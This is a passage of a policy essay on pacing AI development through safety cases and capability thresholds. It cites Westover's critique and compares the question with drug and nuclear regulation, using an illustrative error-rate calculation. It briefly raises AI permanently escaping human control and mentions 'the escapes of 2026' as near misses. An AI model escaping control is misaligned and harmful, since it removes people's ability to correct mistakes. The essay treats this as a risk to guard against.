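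Twelve days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that every company should show it has adequate safeguards before any of its models crosses an agreed level of ability. They would measure ability partly by how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that this measure is hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. A model might therefore cross the agreed level without the measure showing it.

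On the day of that proposal, Westover (2026) argued in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* against relying on safety cases to set the pace of AI. He mainly criticised rules that block a dangerous release. He wrote that such rules may act too late, like planning to brake only when close to a cliff. They also don't stop a spy from stealing the model, or the recipe for it, before release. OpenAI's plan answers part of this objection because it applies during training.

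Westover's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that an AI capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors will therefore have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies may carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". The Nimrod is a good example of what he fears. He also grants that auditors could make the opposite mistake and demand too much, which could delay the benefits of AI or let a rival get ahead.

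### When nobody can correct the mistake

Regulators who demand evidence in advance still make mistakes, and they rely on finding those mistakes later. The painkiller Vioxx passed its trials and went on sale in the United States in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a further trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. One study estimated that by then it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The approval process had failed badly, but doctors noticed the harm and most patients survived it.

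An AI that permanently escaped human control would leave no chance to do this. Suppose, as an invented example, that each new model has a 10% chance of being capable of catastrophe, and that reviewers wrongly accept 30% of the safety cases for dangerous models. Each new model then has a 3% chance of being both dangerous and accepted, so the chance of accepting at least one dangerous model in ten is about 26%. A drug regulator might tolerate that error rate, because it can withdraw a bad drug. Reviewers of advanced AI would need to be far more accurate, or to review far fewer models.

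We can't judge from past cases how accurate they would be, because every case left survivors who could correct the mistake. Near misses, such as the escapes of 2026, are more useful.

Mistaken restrictions are usually easier to undo. Congress dropped the warning label on saccharin in 2000, and Japan has restarted some of its reactors. Those reversals don't help the people who died in unheated homes, but society survives such mistakes and can learn from them. This is a good reason to accept more false alarms about extinction than about smaller risks such as those from sweeteners.

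Westover would begin with limits that don't require anyone to prove danger or safety. For example, companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research. This would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, so it seems to fail the Commission's proportionality test, though the Commission also says that officials may have few options when scientists can't fully assess a risk. A government could start with a fixed limit and relax it for any developer whose safety case convinced independent reviewers. If nobody could write a convincing case, the limit would stay, whereas development would continue under a rule that stops only models shown to be dangerous.
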